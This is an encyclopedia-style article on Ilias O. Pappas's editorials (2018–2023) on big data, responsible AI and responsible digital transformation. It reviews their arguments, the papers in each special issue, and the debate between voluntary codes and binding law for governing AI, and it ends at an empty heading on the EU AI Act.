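# Ilias O. Pappas's editorials on responsible digital transformation for a sustainable society

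## Ilias Pappas and the special issues he co-edited

Ilias O. Pappas is a professor in Norway who studies information systems (IS), the field concerned with how people, organisations and societies build and use computing, and how it changes them. Between 2018 and 2023, he and several groups of colleagues published three editorials in IS journals about what digital technology does and could do for society. The 2018 editorial is about big data, the February 2023 one is about artificial intelligence (AI), and the June 2023 one is about digital transformation, the deep changes digital technology can make to how an organisation or society works. In all three, Pappas and his co-authors want companies, governments, universities and citizens to steer such technology together, towards social and environmental goals as well as profit. Each editorial opens a special issue, a journal issue on a single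 theme, and introduces its research papers.

### Posts and research

Pappas is a full professor in the Department of Computer Science at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim and also a full professor at the University of Agder in Kristiansand, according to his NTNU staff page, *Ilias Pappas*. The lists of editors for the two 2023 special issues give his affiliation as Agder, though he signed the February editorial with both affiliations. He took his doctorate at Ionian University in Corfu, according to *Ilias O. Pappas*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp.

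Much of his earlier work is about what makes people content with a mobile game, a social network or a learning system. He often uses fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions under which an outcome occurs. A standard regression estimates how much each factor adds, whereas this method may show that customers return to a shop either because they trust it and find it cheap, or because they enjoy it, largely regardless of trust. Pappas and Arch Woodside published guidelines for the method in 2021.

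His later papers tend to be about AI in public services, including chatbots in the Norwegian government and citizens' views on AI in welfare offices. Others use interviews with experts, managers and developers to study how organisations put AI principles into practice. He leads a research group at Agder on human-centred AI, which means designing AI around its users' needs and keeping them in control. Inforte's *Pappas, Ilias*, a speaker's biography from a Finnish seminar programme, lists Norway's research council, its welfare administration and the European Commission among the funders of his projects.

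NTNU lists Pappas as an executive editor of *Information Systems Frontiers*, the journal that published both 2023 issues. He also chairs Working Group 6.11 of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), a worldwide body of computing societies. Both issues grew out of the working group's yearly conference.

### How a special issue comes about

A journal's permanent editors hand a special issue to guest editors, who choose a theme, publish a call for papers and oversee the reviewing. In their call for the responsible AI issue, *Responsible AI and Analytics for an Ethical and Inclusive Digitized Society*, Dennehy, Griva and colleagues, for example, asked for manuscripts of about 32 double-spaced pages by 31 October 2021. They promised a first round of reviews by mid-December and a second by mid-March 2022, and wanted final versions by 25 April.

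The guest editors accepted submissions from anyone through an open call and also invited selected papers from a recent conference. Invited authors had to revise their conference papers substantially and attach a letter listing the differences, and a paper with unsatisfactory reviews would still be rejected. Nine papers were accepted after at least two rounds of review, and in some cases four.

The guest editorial comes last. In it, the editors introduce the papers, explain why the theme deserves attention and suggest what researchers should study next. They report no experiment or survey of their own, and university catalogues reflect this. The University of Turku, where co-author Matti Mäntymäki works, lists Dennehy, Griva and colleagues (2023), *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Information Systems*, as a "non-refereed article in a scientific journal". King Fahd University of Petroleum and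 Minerals in Saudi Arabia lists Pappas, Mikalef and colleagues, *Responsible Digital Transformation for a Sustainable Society*, as an editorial.

An editorial can still be important. The Saudi record lists 110 citations for the June 2023 piece in Scopus, a large citation database, which is a lot for nine pages. But citations measure use, and a reader who wants to know whether a claim in an editorial is true has to go to the research behind it. The papers in the same issue are the obvious place to start, though they are not a fully independent check, because the guest editors chose them and sometimes wrote them. Patrick Mikalef is the lead author of one of the five papers in the 2018 issue, and Yogesh Dwivedi is the lead author of one of the seventeen in the June 2023 issue.

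Pappas is the only person who co-wrote all three editorials. The views in each belong to everyone who signed it.

| Editorial | Main title | Journal | Authors, in order | Papers in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Big data and business analytics ecosystems* | *Information Systems and e-Business Management* | Pappas, Mikalef, Giannakos, Krogstie, Lekakos | 5 |
| February 2023 | *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Information Systems* | *Information Systems Frontiers* | Dennehy, Griva, Pouloudi, Dwivedi, Mäntymäki, Pappas | 9 |
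| June 2023 | *Responsible Digital Transformation for a Sustainable Society* | *Information Systems Frontiers* | Pappas, Mikalef, Dwivedi, Jaccheri, Krogstie | 17 |

They are also a small share of his guest editorials. dblp lists several more from the same years, including two from 2021, one on AI and business value and one on socially responsible systems development.

### From the 2016 call to the 2023 issues

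The sequence begins on 1 March 2016, when Pappas sent a call for papers, *Special Issue on Big Data and Business Analytics Ecosystems* (Pappas, 2016), to the main mailing list of IS scholars, with a deadline of 16 October. Big data are very large and varied collections of information that people and machines generate through purchases, social media posts and sensor readings. Business analytics is the use of such data to make decisions. The editors use "ecosystem" to mean all the firms, public bodies, universities and individuals who produce and use the data and depend on one another in doing so.

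The call's title mentions only data and analytics, but the editorial published two years later had the subtitle "paving the way towards digital transformation and sustainable societies". The group has kept this social theme since. Pappas and Mikalef used it in their next project, a conference in their own city. In November 2018, Mikalef invited workshop proposals for the 18th IFIP Conference on e-Business, e-Services and e-Society (I3E) in *IFIP 6.11 I3E Conference 2019, Trondheim, Norway* (Mikalef, 2018). The conference was held from 18 to 20 September 2019 under the theme "Digital transformation for a sustainable society in the 21st century".

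The June 2023 issue did grow out of this conference. The organisers received 138 submissions and ran a double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. In the preface to the proceedings, *Digital Transformation for a Sustainable Society in the 21st Century*, Pappas, Mikalef and colleagues (2019) announced two special issues for the best papers, one of them in *Information Systems Frontiers*. A volume of workshop papers followed under the same title (Pappas, Mikalef and colleagues, 2020). The journal issue's five editors, who had all edited the proceedings too, shortened the title to *Digital Transformation for a Sustainable Society* (Pappas, Mikalef and colleagues, 2023).

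The issue was finished nearly four years after the conference. The journal put the papers online as they became ready, between 25 July 2020 and 30 May 2022, so even the newest was a year old when the editorial came out. The editors were therefore interpreting older research using newer ideas. A study of Italian manufacturers that went online in July 2020 has "Industry 4.0" in its title, while the editorial describes a shift to Industry 5.0.

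The responsible AI issue started later than the other one but came out four months earlier. I3E had meanwhile moved towards questions of responsibility. The 2020 proceedings, which Pappas co-edited for a meeting in South Africa, were about the responsible design and use of information technology. The 20th conference, held in Galway, Ireland, from 1 to 3 September 2021, was titled "Responsible AI and Analytics for an Ethical and Inclusive Digitized Society". The special issue used the same title and had the same six editors, who invited papers from the Galway conference. The editorial by Dennehy, Griva and colleagues (2022), *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Information Systems*, went online on 23 December 2022 and into print in February 2023, so some catalogues date it to 2022 and others to 2023.

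### The basic concepts

Digital transformation is a change in how an organisation works and relates to the public through its use of digital technology. A tax office makes such a change when it fills in each return from employers' data and asks citizens only to check the result, whereas scanning its paper forms only digitises them. The term also applies to whole societies. Fan, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, a study of climate scenarios, apply it to the widespread use of digital technologies in ways that reshape social and economic activity, "both for better and for worse".

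Responsible AI is the design, use and governance of AI so that it is fair, explainable, accountable and safe for those it affects. AI is explainable if people can learn why it reached a result, and accountable if some person or organisation answers for that result. AI governance is the rules, roles and procedures through which an organisation or a state controls how people build and use AI. It can be voluntary, such as a company's own ethics board, or binding, such as a law enforced with fines.

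Corporate digital responsibility (CDR) covers the duties a company accepts for the effects of its data and digital technology, usually beyond what the law requires. Herden, Alliu and colleagues (2021), in *Corporate Digital Responsibility*, collected existing definitions and found that they differ widely. Some writers call CDR a voluntary commitment, while others count obeying the law as part of it. Herden and colleagues take the broader view and treat CDR as an extension of corporate social responsibility, with four levels. The first two are finding a business model that survives in a digital market and obeying laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation. The third is ethical conduct that no law demands, for which they cite the software company SAP's advisory panel on AI, and the fourth is philanthropy, such as paying for digital projects with a social purpose. Of the twenty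 topics they list under CDR, ten are social, eight concern the governance of data and systems, and two are environmental (electronic waste, and energy use with its carbon emissions).

Industry 4.0 refers to factories in which connected sensors, software and robots exchange data and adjust production with little human help. *Challenges of the Biopharmaceutical Industry in the Application of Prescriptive Maintenance*, a literature review, traces it to the 2011 Hannover Fair, a German trade show, and describes its focus as efficiency and productivity. Industry 5.0 is a European policy idea that keeps the technology but widens the aims. Khan, Tumrani and colleagues (2026), in *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, describe three pillars in the European Commission's version: the needs and rights of workers, respect for environmental limits, and resilience, the capacity to withstand and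 recover from disruption. A typical example is a robot that works beside a person and does the heavy lifting, where an earlier design would have replaced the worker. Khan and colleagues doubt that this amounts to a fifth industrial revolution, because Industry 5.0 has no new technical basis of its own, as steam and electricity did. They see it as a change in what companies use existing machines for.

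Shared value is the term business scholars Michael Porter and Mark Kramer use for business activity that earns a profit and eases a social problem at the same time. For example, an electricity company would create shared value if it sold software at a profit and the software actually cut household consumption. The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are the 17 goals that the members of the United Nations adopted in 2015 for 2030. They range from ending poverty and hunger to clean energy and action on climate change, so "sustainable" in this literature covers social conditions as well as the natural environment.

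The title of the June 2023 editorial uses the phrase "responsible digital transformation", which combines several of these ideas. Broadly, it means digital transformation in which organisations take responsibility for the effects on people, society and the environment as well as on profit, but scholars dispute the exact meaning. In another editorial, *Responsibility of/in digital transformation*, Zimmer, Jarvelainen and colleagues (2023) distinguish between how an organisation carries out the change and what the change leads to. Either can be responsible without the other. For example, a city may consult its residents at length before it installs traffic cameras and still end up with a system that fines poorer districts more heavily for the same driving.

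## The editorials' case for responsible digital transformation

The three editorials call for cooperation because solving problems such as pollution or poor public health requires data, skills and authority that no single organisation has. Pappas and his co-authors believe information systems researchers can help. Each editorial discusses different technology, and the editors expect more harm from some technologies than from others.

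### The 2018 model

The 2018 editorial sets out the argument as the Digital Transformation and Sustainability (DTS) model, a diagram with no equations or measurements. It shows who takes part in a big data ecosystem, what they must be able to do, and what should result if they can do it.

The editors warn that the members of such an ecosystem may find it hard to cooperate because they have different beliefs and ways of deciding. They want researchers to find out what each member needs and can do.

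The DTS model has five kinds of actor. Universities, industry and government come from the "triple helix", an older model of innovation. Later scholars added civil society to make a "quadruple helix". The DTS model adds individuals, by whom the editors mainly mean entrepreneurs. They separate entrepreneurs from the rest of civil society because one person with a good idea and some open data can sometimes transform a market. All five are "data actors" because they both produce and use data.

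Each actor has to build a "big data analytics capability", the ability to use technology and talent to work with data. This takes equipment and other basic resources, and people with technical and managerial skills. It also takes two things that are harder to buy: a data-driven culture, in which decision-makers rely more on evidence than on instinct, and organisational learning, which means using existing knowledge while continuing to look for new knowledge.

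Actors with this capability should then create value, change how business works and change society. They learn from the experience, improve their capability and repeat the steps.

The editors suggest combining data from smartphones with older services such as water supply. A leaking water network shows how the model could work. The water company has meter readings, the city has maps of the pipes and the authority to dig up roads, and a university has researchers who can predict statistically where leaks occur. Residents report puddles, perhaps through an app written by a local entrepreneur. None of them could find most of the leaks alone, but together they save water, and the company starts to repair pipes before they burst. The repair records then improve the next predictions.

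The five papers in the issue mostly support the early steps of the editorials' argument. Knabke and Olbrich surveyed 110 people in various industries and found that well-trained staff and a suitable organisational structure help a company adapt its data systems quickly. Golightly and colleagues interviewed experts on predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to repair equipment before it fails. They concluded that designers should start from the decision a user has to make rather than from the available data. A study by He and colleagues analysed about half a million tweets about two large American retailers to compare their service. As the editors describe them, none of the five papers measured a change in society or the environment.

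The editors acknowledge this gap, writing that the social value of big data "still remains unclear" and that most studies overlook its use in solving social problems. The link from capability to a sustainable society is therefore a hypothesis. Their definition of capability makes this hypothesis harder to test because the definition already includes the aim of societal change. To test it, a researcher would have to measure an organisation's skills and equipment separately from their social effects.

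It is also unclear how well the model fits actors other than companies. The editors take the idea of capability from research on how companies gain an advantage over competitors. A residents' association has no competitors and may have no staff, and the editors do not explain what a data-driven culture would look like in such a group.

The editorials' research agenda has four parts. The first is how far data actors can shape digital transformation from below, when most data analysis is top-down. The second is data regulation that allows for differences between countries and cultures, and the third is whether leaders are willing to base their decisions on data. The fourth and broadest is data-driven sustainable development, which covers how data-driven methods can develop alongside existing practices and how the design of technology should change.

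### The fitness-tracker example

The 2018 editorial illustrates shared benefit with a workplace wellness programme in which a company offers free fitness trackers to employees who agree to reach certain activity goals. In the editors' account, the employees exercise more and become healthier, which also improves their families' lives. The company gets more productive staff, the government spends less on medical care over time, and researchers may get data for medical studies.

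The editors cite no study showing that such programmes bring these gains, and they do not discuss what employees give up. Many trackers record heart rate and sleep as well as steps, so an employer with access to the data might learn that someone is ill or pregnant before that person has told anyone at work. Because the same employer decides on promotions and redundancies, employees have reason to worry even if no manager ever misuses the data.

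It is also doubtful how freely employees consent. An employee who turns down the tracker may look uncommitted, especially if most colleagues have accepted one. People with a disability, a chronic illness or small children may be unable to reach a goal that others find easy. And agreeing to wear a tracker for an employer does not mean agreeing to take part in a medical study.

A better design could meet most of these objections. An outside clinic could hold the data and give the company only averages for large groups. Employees could set their own goals, leave without a penalty and decide separately about medical research. The company would still benefit if its staff became healthier. The editors hope that open data will let individuals choose what to share, but they do not apply this idea to the employees in their example. The DTS model makes this omission easy to miss because it treats the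 company as a single actor, so employees have no separate say in what the company does with their data.

### From analytics to AI

The 2018 editors recognized that data could be misused. They were writing as the scandal broke over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data for political marketing in the 2016 US election. They concluded that privacy problems would continue despite the European Union's new data protection regulation and that the culture around data had to change. But they also described the lack of agreed rules as a barrier to adopting big data, and most of the editorial is about how to get more value from data.

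Three years later, Dennehy, Pappas and colleagues (2021), in *Socially responsible information systems development*, turned to how people build software and what AI could add. They wanted developers to make ethical decisions within their normal working methods, instead of leaving ethics to professional bodies. They also called for work on the SDGs and agreed with earlier critics that the field's response had been "dismal and at best marginal".

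The six papers they introduced suggest that progress was slow because IS scholars often study business technology, and a call for papers on social responsibility does not quickly change that. Bawack and Ahmad surveyed 153 people about what makes software teams keep using analytics. Banerjee and colleagues studied tweets about unreleased Apple and Samsung phones and watches. Taylor and colleagues, whose paper had the clearest social purpose, asked whether a hospital could prevent readmissions by recording more about each heart patient's circumstances before discharge.

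### Harms and remedies in the February 2023 editorial

Dennehy, Griva and their co-authors begin the February 2023 editorial with the benefits of AI, such as safer workplaces and more resilient supply chains, but give much more space to the risks. Among their examples of bias is a recruiting tool that they say Amazon trained on masculine language and that then marked down women's CVs. They also mention biased AI in courts and racial bias in clinical algorithms. Their examples of exclusion include a Nikon model for detecting when people blink, which they say was trained on data that left out Asian people.

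The editors are especially concerned about opaque decisions in the public sector. Governments increasingly use AI in areas such as healthcare and traffic, and even technical experts may struggle to judge whether a particular decision deserves trust. Citizens usually have only one welfare office, unlike customers, who can often go elsewhere if they distrust a shop's algorithm. The editors fear that people will lose trust in the algorithms their governments use.

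The editorials propose three main remedies. The first is "human-AI hybrids", in which people and AI systems work together and the system learns from the people. The second is explainable AI, which they describe as turning black boxes into glass boxes. The third is for organisations to put ethical principles into everyday practice through responsible design, governance and education. The editorials acknowledge that this work can be stressful, and cite reports of burnout in companies' responsible AI teams.

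Explainability would help with the recruiting tool, because an auditor who could see that certain words lowered a candidate's score would know what to fix. It would help less with the blink detector. The manufacturer could have found that fault by testing the camera on more people, without any explanation of the model, and could fix it only by collecting more varied images. The editors claim only that transparency makes it easier to reduce bias.

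Human-AI hybrids raise a harder problem. In a paper in the same issue, Dattathrani and De studied a technician who used an AI system to screen patients for early-stage breast cancer. They argue that AI has more influence over such work than traditional technology does. If so, a person can remain part of a process while the system has more effect on the result than they do. A hospital would need to know how often its technicians disagree with the system and how often they are right when they do.

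The editors also want people to think critically about what AI systems produce. Their reason is confusing because they write that "it seems inevitable to completely regulate" AI, but the passage suggests they meant "impossible". The difference matters because users' critical thinking is a much weaker safeguard without complete regulation.

### Three calls for research

The February 2023 editorial ends with three requests. The most ambitious is for academic disciplines, policymakers, governments and the wider public to find new ways of using AI to achieve the SDGs. The editors do not name a goal, target or measure, which keeps the invitation open to everyone but means almost any useful AI project could count as a response. A team that chose the health goal, for example, could name a disease, a country and a death rate to reduce, so that others could later check whether the rate had fallen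 and whether AI had contributed.

Choosing a goal would also reveal conflicts between goals. The SDGs include both economic growth and climate action, and an AI system that helps a factory produce more may support growth but hinder climate action.

In their call, the editors assume a link between responsible AI and the SDGs but do not explain it in detail. In most of the editorial, responsible AI is about preventing harm, whereas the SDGs are about doing good. A shop's recommendation system could be fair and explainable without advancing any of the goals. In the same issue, Bawack and Bonhoure study what makes consumers buy the products such systems recommend. Conversely, a diagnostic tool could save many lives and still work badly for a minority missing from its training data. The best argument for joining the two is that harm tends to undermine the good. For example, patients who have reason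 to distrust a tool may stay away from the clinic, so the tool cannot help them.

Second, the editors ask for future-oriented inquiry, which means studying possible futures to design better systems now. They suggest that researchers use immersive virtual experiences to explore scenarios. For example, hospital staff might spend an hour in a simulated ward where an AI system has failed and discover which records they need on paper. The editors want to use such insights to design more resilient information systems.

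The third request is for research on auditing AI systems to promote transparency, accountability and trust. This is the easiest of the three to turn into a study. For example, an auditor could give a hiring tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. Auditing also addresses a weakness in the editors' emphasis on trust. An organisation can win trust through good publicity, but a competent audit can provide evidence of whether its system deserves that trust.

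### The wider case in June 2023

The June 2023 editorial has the broadest scope. In its abstract, Pappas and colleagues call on the five actors of the DTS model (academia, private organisations, public organisations, civil society and individuals) to develop digital business models together, again with the aim of shared value. They connect this aim to corporate digital responsibility, Industry 5.0, partnerships between people and AI, and sustainable ICT, which broadly means computing that does less damage to the environment.

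These ideas apply to different parts of the same project. Suppose a manufacturer installs an AI system that predicts when its machines will fail. Under Industry 5.0, the company would want the system to make the mechanics' work safer and better as well as cheaper. A partnership between people and AI would let a mechanic see why the system predicts a fault, and overrule it. Corporate digital responsibility would cover what the sensors reveal about the mechanics, such as how long each repair takes, even where the law lets the company use that information freely. Sustainable ICT would mean weighing the electricity the system uses, and the sensors the company eventually throws away, against the spare parts the system saves.

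Pappas and colleagues also want systematic approaches that cover several dimensions of sustainability, and research that crosses disciplines. At the factory, an engineer can measure the energy saved, but is probably not the best person to find out whether the mechanics feel watched or whether the town has lost jobs. A company that looked only at energy could call the project sustainable without noticing either problem.

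The idea of responsible digital transformation comes more from the editors than from the papers they introduce. Of the seventeen papers in the issue that Pappas and colleagues edited, only Mohammad Merhi's, on barriers to responsible AI, has the word "responsible" in its title. Others are about virtual reality in tourism or IT standards within companies. The idea is best read as a proposal for future research rather than a conclusion of the seventeen studies.

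### What changed between 2018 and 2023

All three editorials rely on cooperation, but neither the 2018 model nor the February 2023 editorial specifies who decides when participants disagree. If a company wants to keep its customers' data to train an AI system and the customers want it deleted, more cooperation may not settle the matter, and someone has to have the final say.

The main change is in what the editors see as the obstacle to a better society. In 2018 it is largely a lack of capability. Organisations have data but lack the skills, culture and partnerships to use them well. By February 2023, the editors' concern is that even a highly capable organisation can build a system that discriminates, so it also needs to ask whom the system might hurt.

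In the 2018 editorial, ordinary people are mostly consumers, citizens and sources of data, though the editors hope these people will become more active. In the 2023 editorials, they are also workers who share tasks with AI and people whom an algorithm may treat unfairly.

The environment becomes part of the argument gradually. Despite the 2018 editorial's subtitle, the DTS model has no separate component for energy use or waste. The February 2023 editorial covers the environment mainly through the SDGs. The editors don't make the footprint of computing itself part of the case until June 2023, when they ask organisations to build sustainable ICT into their digital projects.

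### Later editorials

Pappas has continued to write editorials, and those on his NTNU publication list have moved to more specific subjects. None of the titles from 2024 to 2026 uses the phrase "responsible digital transformation". A 2024 editorial is about closing the gap between research and practice, and one from 2025 is about how the art world imagines the future of AI. He also co-wrote *Editorial* (2026) with Tona, Fischer and colleagues for the *Scandinavian Journal of Information Systems*, which he co-edits.

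Cuel, Ceci and colleagues (2024) come closest to the earlier argument in *Transformation and Sustainability of Digital Platforms and Ecosystems*, which returns to the idea of an ecosystem. They find that despite abundant research, questions remain about how such ecosystems work and grow, who governs them and how their members relate to one another. They connect these questions mainly to electronic commerce. They do not withdraw the 2018 case for cooperation, but they leave open much of what cooperation would need to work.

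Harfouche, Merhi and colleagues, a group that includes Denis Dennehy but not Pappas, wrote a more direct successor to the call to use AI for the SDGs. They propose a framework for aligning technology with the goals and introduce eight papers on subjects including smart homes and the stages organisations go through as they get better at using AI.

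## Voluntary governance or binding rules for responsible AI

The February 2023 editorial calls on organisations to put ethical principles into practice, but it does not specify what should happen to those that ignore these principles. Some scholars expect companies and public bodies to make their AI responsible through ethics codes, internal governance and corporate digital responsibility (CDR). Others think organisations will do so reliably only if the law requires it and someone can punish those that fail. Almost everyone wants both codes and laws, but they disagree about which to rely on when the responsible choice costs money.

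Four of the nine papers in the responsible AI issue are directly about governance, and the other five touch on it. In the editors' summaries, none of the nine teams measures whether any form of governance made an AI system less harmful. This is partly because the editors wrote in their call for papers, *Responsible AI and Analytics for an Ethical and Inclusive Digitized Society*, that they were particularly interested in theory-building studies and frameworks for assessing responsible use.

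### The case for voluntary governance

One argument for voluntary governance is that a company can adopt a code in weeks, while a law may take years and describe a technology that has since changed. Koniakou (2022), in *From the “rush to ethics” to the “race for governance”*, opposes relying on ethics codes but lists several of their strengths. They give researchers and lawmakers time to catch up. Engineers can turn them into technical requirements, and people from different fields can use them as a common starting point for later standards and laws. Codes have also changed what counts as progress in AI, which developers used to judge almost entirely by technical performance. Norms can also work without legal enforcement, because people avoid many legal acts for fear of disgrace.

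Voluntary rules can also go into more detail than a law, since few legislators would try to write rules for one company's projects. In *From principles to practice*, Johnson, Christ and colleagues (2024) report early findings from interviews with companies that have adopted CDR. The compliance officer of a pharmaceutical company said that employees were grateful for guidance on matters such as using generative AI at work. Another company has a tool that estimates a project's ethical risks from its characteristics and suggests ways to remove them.

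Johnson and his co-authors support CDR, which makes their account of its limits more persuasive. Companies write, carry out and check their own CDR policies. They usually consult groups that are easy to represent on an advisory board, and can overlook people who never use a system but are harmed by its bias. There is also no agreed way to measure what CDR achieves, so managers struggle to justify the expense to shareholders, and outsiders struggle to tell which programmes are serious and which are only for show. Some of the companies named compliance with the EU's data protection law as a main result of their CDR work, so part of the apparent success of voluntary governance may be due to the law.

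In 2018, *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* found plenty of sound ethical principles but little evidence that organisations had acted on them. It recommended ethics training for all staff and a confidential way for employees to raise concerns, among other measures. Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, still saw gaps in how well AI practitioners from different professions knew, discussed and carried out the guidelines.

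### The case for binding rules

Koniakou thinks better training would not be enough, because the problem lies partly in incentives. A company that breaks its own code may damage its reputation or lose its membership of a professional body, but the companies that dominate AI can afford public relations work to repair the damage. She cites a survey on the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, which found that the code had little effect on people's decisions without other incentives.

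Codes are also weak because they are vague. Koniakou cites an inventory of more than 170 sets of AI guidelines. Most of them endorse fairness, but two companies can promise it and mean different things. A lender might call its system fair if it applies the same income threshold to everyone, while a critic might judge it by how many people in each ethnic group get a loan. Koniakou quotes Philip Alston, a United Nations human rights expert, who said that "as long as you are focused on ethics, it's mine against yours".

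Koniakou also doubts the motives behind some codes. In most cases, large technology companies published principles before governments became involved, and so helped define what "ethical AI" means. Several scholars she cites suspect that some companies did this to avoid regulation, a practice critics call "ethics washing". This motive would be hard to prove for any one company, but even a sincere company has a conflict of interest when it judges a product it wants to sell.

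According to Johnson and colleagues, the online tutoring company iTutorGroup used recruitment software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men over 60. In August 2023, the company paid 365,000 dollars to settle a case with the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The existing ban on age discrimination covered software, so no special AI law was needed. However, the settlement came after applicants had already been rejected, and an internal check before launch might have prevented this. The case supports both binding rules on who is responsible for harm and voluntary governance as a cheaper way to prevent it.

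### Human rights duties for companies

Koniakou's own proposal goes further than most AI legislation. International human rights law mainly governs how a state treats the people under its power. States must respect rights by not violating them, protect them by preventing violations, and fulfil them by helping people to enjoy them. Companies have no direct duties under the treaties, so if a private company's algorithm discriminates against someone, that person depends on whatever protection their country's national law provides.

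In her view, this arrangement no longer reflects who holds power. Human rights law developed to protect individuals from the state because the state was far more powerful, and some multinational companies now have a similar advantage. She therefore wants human rights duties to apply directly to companies that develop or use AI, either as part of AI governance or through a new treaty.

*Do world-wide policy initiatives for regulating health care related artificial intelligence safeguard the declaration of Helsinki?* (2026), on AI in medicine, describes human rights as already legally binding on private companies as well as governments. That is true where national law passes human rights duties on to companies, but Koniakou's argument is about places where it does not.

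Human rights have an advantage over company codes because most states have already accepted at least one of the main treaties. They still need interpretation, since freedom from discrimination is about as abstract as fairness until a court decides what it requires of a credit-scoring system. A court can settle that question with a decision that binds both sides, which is the main difference from company codes. A new treaty would need states to sign it and then enforce it against companies that bring them jobs and taxes. Koniakou's paper is a legal argument, so it can show that such duties would fill a gap but not how well they would work.

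### Governance in three energy companies

The Norwegian study *Toward AI Governance* (Papagiannidis, Enholm and colleagues, 2022) examines voluntary governance more closely than any other paper in the issue. It draws on company documents and interviews with 15 managers, analysts and developers at three energy companies with 100 to 530 employees. Two of the researchers, Patrick Mikalef and John Krogstie, co-wrote the 2018 and June 2023 editorials with Pappas.

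The researchers sorted the companies' practices into structural, procedural and relational ones. Structural practices include deciding who may see which data and how much money a project gets. Procedural practices cover building, testing and monitoring the systems. Relational practices cover how developers work with experts and the people who use the results.

Company A, which produces hydropower and wind power and trades energy, took many precautions. Experts in the field led its AI projects, developers tested models on live data, and a local system could take over if the cloud service failed. When something went wrong, developers met with other staff to work out the cause. The company also gave reducing prediction errors priority over raising profit margins. These precautions were in its own interest, since a bad forecast would hurt the company.

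Company C helps households manage their heating and car charging, so it was the only one of the three companies with serious privacy concerns. The other two mainly used environmental data that anyone could obtain. Company C was also the only one with a dedicated privacy team, which an employee said handled privacy and "how to comply with the regulations". Its staff could explain the AI's decisions to customers, apparently because customers kept asking about them.

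Company C responded to both customers and the law. When it was small, almost all employees could see its data. As it grew, it made them ask for permission, although the same employee said that developers and data scientists still had access to "basically everything". The study cannot show whether the company would have set up a privacy team without data protection law. But the clearest example of protection for outsiders in the three cases is the one most closely tied to a binding rule.

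Employees had less protection. At Companies A and B, some feared that AI would take their jobs, and Company A held regular meetings to explain why it still needed them. Papagiannidis and colleagues recommend such conversations and suggest managers assure staff that AI will not replace them. This may calm people and help them work with the system, but a manager's promise would be easier to break after a budget cut than a clause in an employment agreement.

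The researchers mostly judge governance by what it does for the company. They report lower maintenance costs, more reliable systems and a competitive advantage as its benefits, and their model includes legal constraints among the obstacles to AI. One employee of Company B said, without naming the currency, that AI had helped cut a yearly cost from about two million to around ten thousand. Nobody interviewed the customers or tested the systems independently. The study gives good reason to expect voluntary governance to prevent failures that hurt the company, but it provides much less evidence about failures that hurt others.

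Mohammad Merhi's *An Assessment of the Barriers Impacting Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, from the June 2023 issue, went online on the same day as the Norwegian study. The word "barriers" implies an organisation that wants responsible AI but faces obstacles, whereas Koniakou worries about organisations that do not want it enough to pay for it.

### What experts wanted from the EU

Two papers in the issue examine what people hoped for while the EU was preparing its AI law. In one, Matti Minkkinen and Matti Mäntymäki of the University of Turku studied the EU's expectations and experts' responses to them with Markus Zimmer. Mäntymäki also co-edited the issue.

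They first analysed five EU documents from 2018 to 2020 and found four main expectations. The EU expected trust to be the foundation of responsible AI, and ethics and competitiveness to support each other. It also wanted a European approach based on European values, and saw Europe as a global leader in the field. They then interviewed 15 developers, consultants, researchers and other experts, mostly in Europe, and identified five kinds of response.

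| Response | What the expert does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing | Repeats the expectation | Responsible AI from one side earns trust from the other |
| Translating | Works out practical steps | A professional association should oversee AI auditors |
| Extending | Adds a new idea | Consumers could steer AI through what they buy |
| Scrutinising | Questions whether the expectation makes sense | Nobody has a clear answer to what ethical software is |
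| Rooting | Points to obstacles in the real world | Commercial interests often win over transparency |

The need for binding rules depends most on whether responsible AI will make companies more competitive, as expected. The European Commission called ethical AI "a win-win proposition" because it would respect people's rights and also give European companies an attractive brand. If that is right, companies should adopt it with little compulsion. But a German AI developer told the researchers that commercial interests often prevail at big companies. A British specialist in AI auditing expected a huge market once the EU's rules became law, as had happened with privacy, which suggests that responsible AI can be good business partly because of the law.

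Fifteen interviews can show the range of opinions but not how common each one is. Many of the experts also worked on responsible AI and might gain from more demand for it.

Polyviou and Zamani (2023), in *Are we nearly there yet?*, used letters that people and organisations sent to the European Commission during a public consultation between February and June 2020. They compared the letter writers' "desires" for Europe's AI strategy with the "realities" of AI at the time. They grouped the results under six headings: ecosystems, education, liability, data, governance and autonomy. The data heading covers having enough data and protecting it.

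Some of these aims can be met voluntarily. For example, a university can start a course on AI without a new law. Liability for damage caused by AI is different, because a company's ethics code does not normally give an injured outsider the right to sue. The people who wrote to Brussels were academics, policymakers, industry figures and others who already knew a good deal about AI, and people whom an algorithm had wrongly refused a benefit were probably less likely to write.

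### The other five papers

Fred Niederman and Elizabeth Baker ask whether AI raises new ethical problems, and they offer three ways to view it. AI may be one more computer application, in which case an older framework of privacy, accuracy, property and access covers much of what matters. It may also produce results that nobody could predict from its code and data, which is a problem for any rule that lists forbidden results. Or it may make people rethink reasoning and imagination. According to the editorial's summary of their paper, AI was far from replicating human capabilities at the time, but having anticipated the ethical issues would help if such abilities emerged.

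Dattathrani and De, who studied the technician screening for breast cancer, propose several dimensions for comparing what people and AI systems contribute to an action, without assuming that either matters more. This comparison bears on accountability because a hospital or court that blames the technician for a missed tumour should know how much the AI system shaped the decision.

In a four-year project at a scientific research centre, Harfouche and colleagues designed an AI system that draws on experts' intuition as well as their written knowledge, and keeps the experts involved as it learns. The organisation wanted their knowledge, so it had its own reason to keep people in the process, as the energy companies did.

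Chen and colleagues studied chatbots in business education. They first used a chatbot to interview 215 undergraduates about the benefits and problems of such chatbots. They then built another one to teach basic AI concepts to 195 students, and concluded that chatbots can teach simple material in an engaging and confidential way. But students have to trust that their conversations will stay confidential, unless a contract or a law restricts what the university and its supplier can do with them.

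Bawack and Bonhoure combined the results of 72 articles on social recommender systems, which use information from people's social connections to suggest products. They found 52 factors that earlier researchers had linked to shoppers' intention to buy, and sorted them into 12 categories. A shop could use this knowledge to help its customers or to push them into buying things they do not need. The shop earns money either way, so self-interest gives it little reason to avoid pushing them.

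### The EU AI Act

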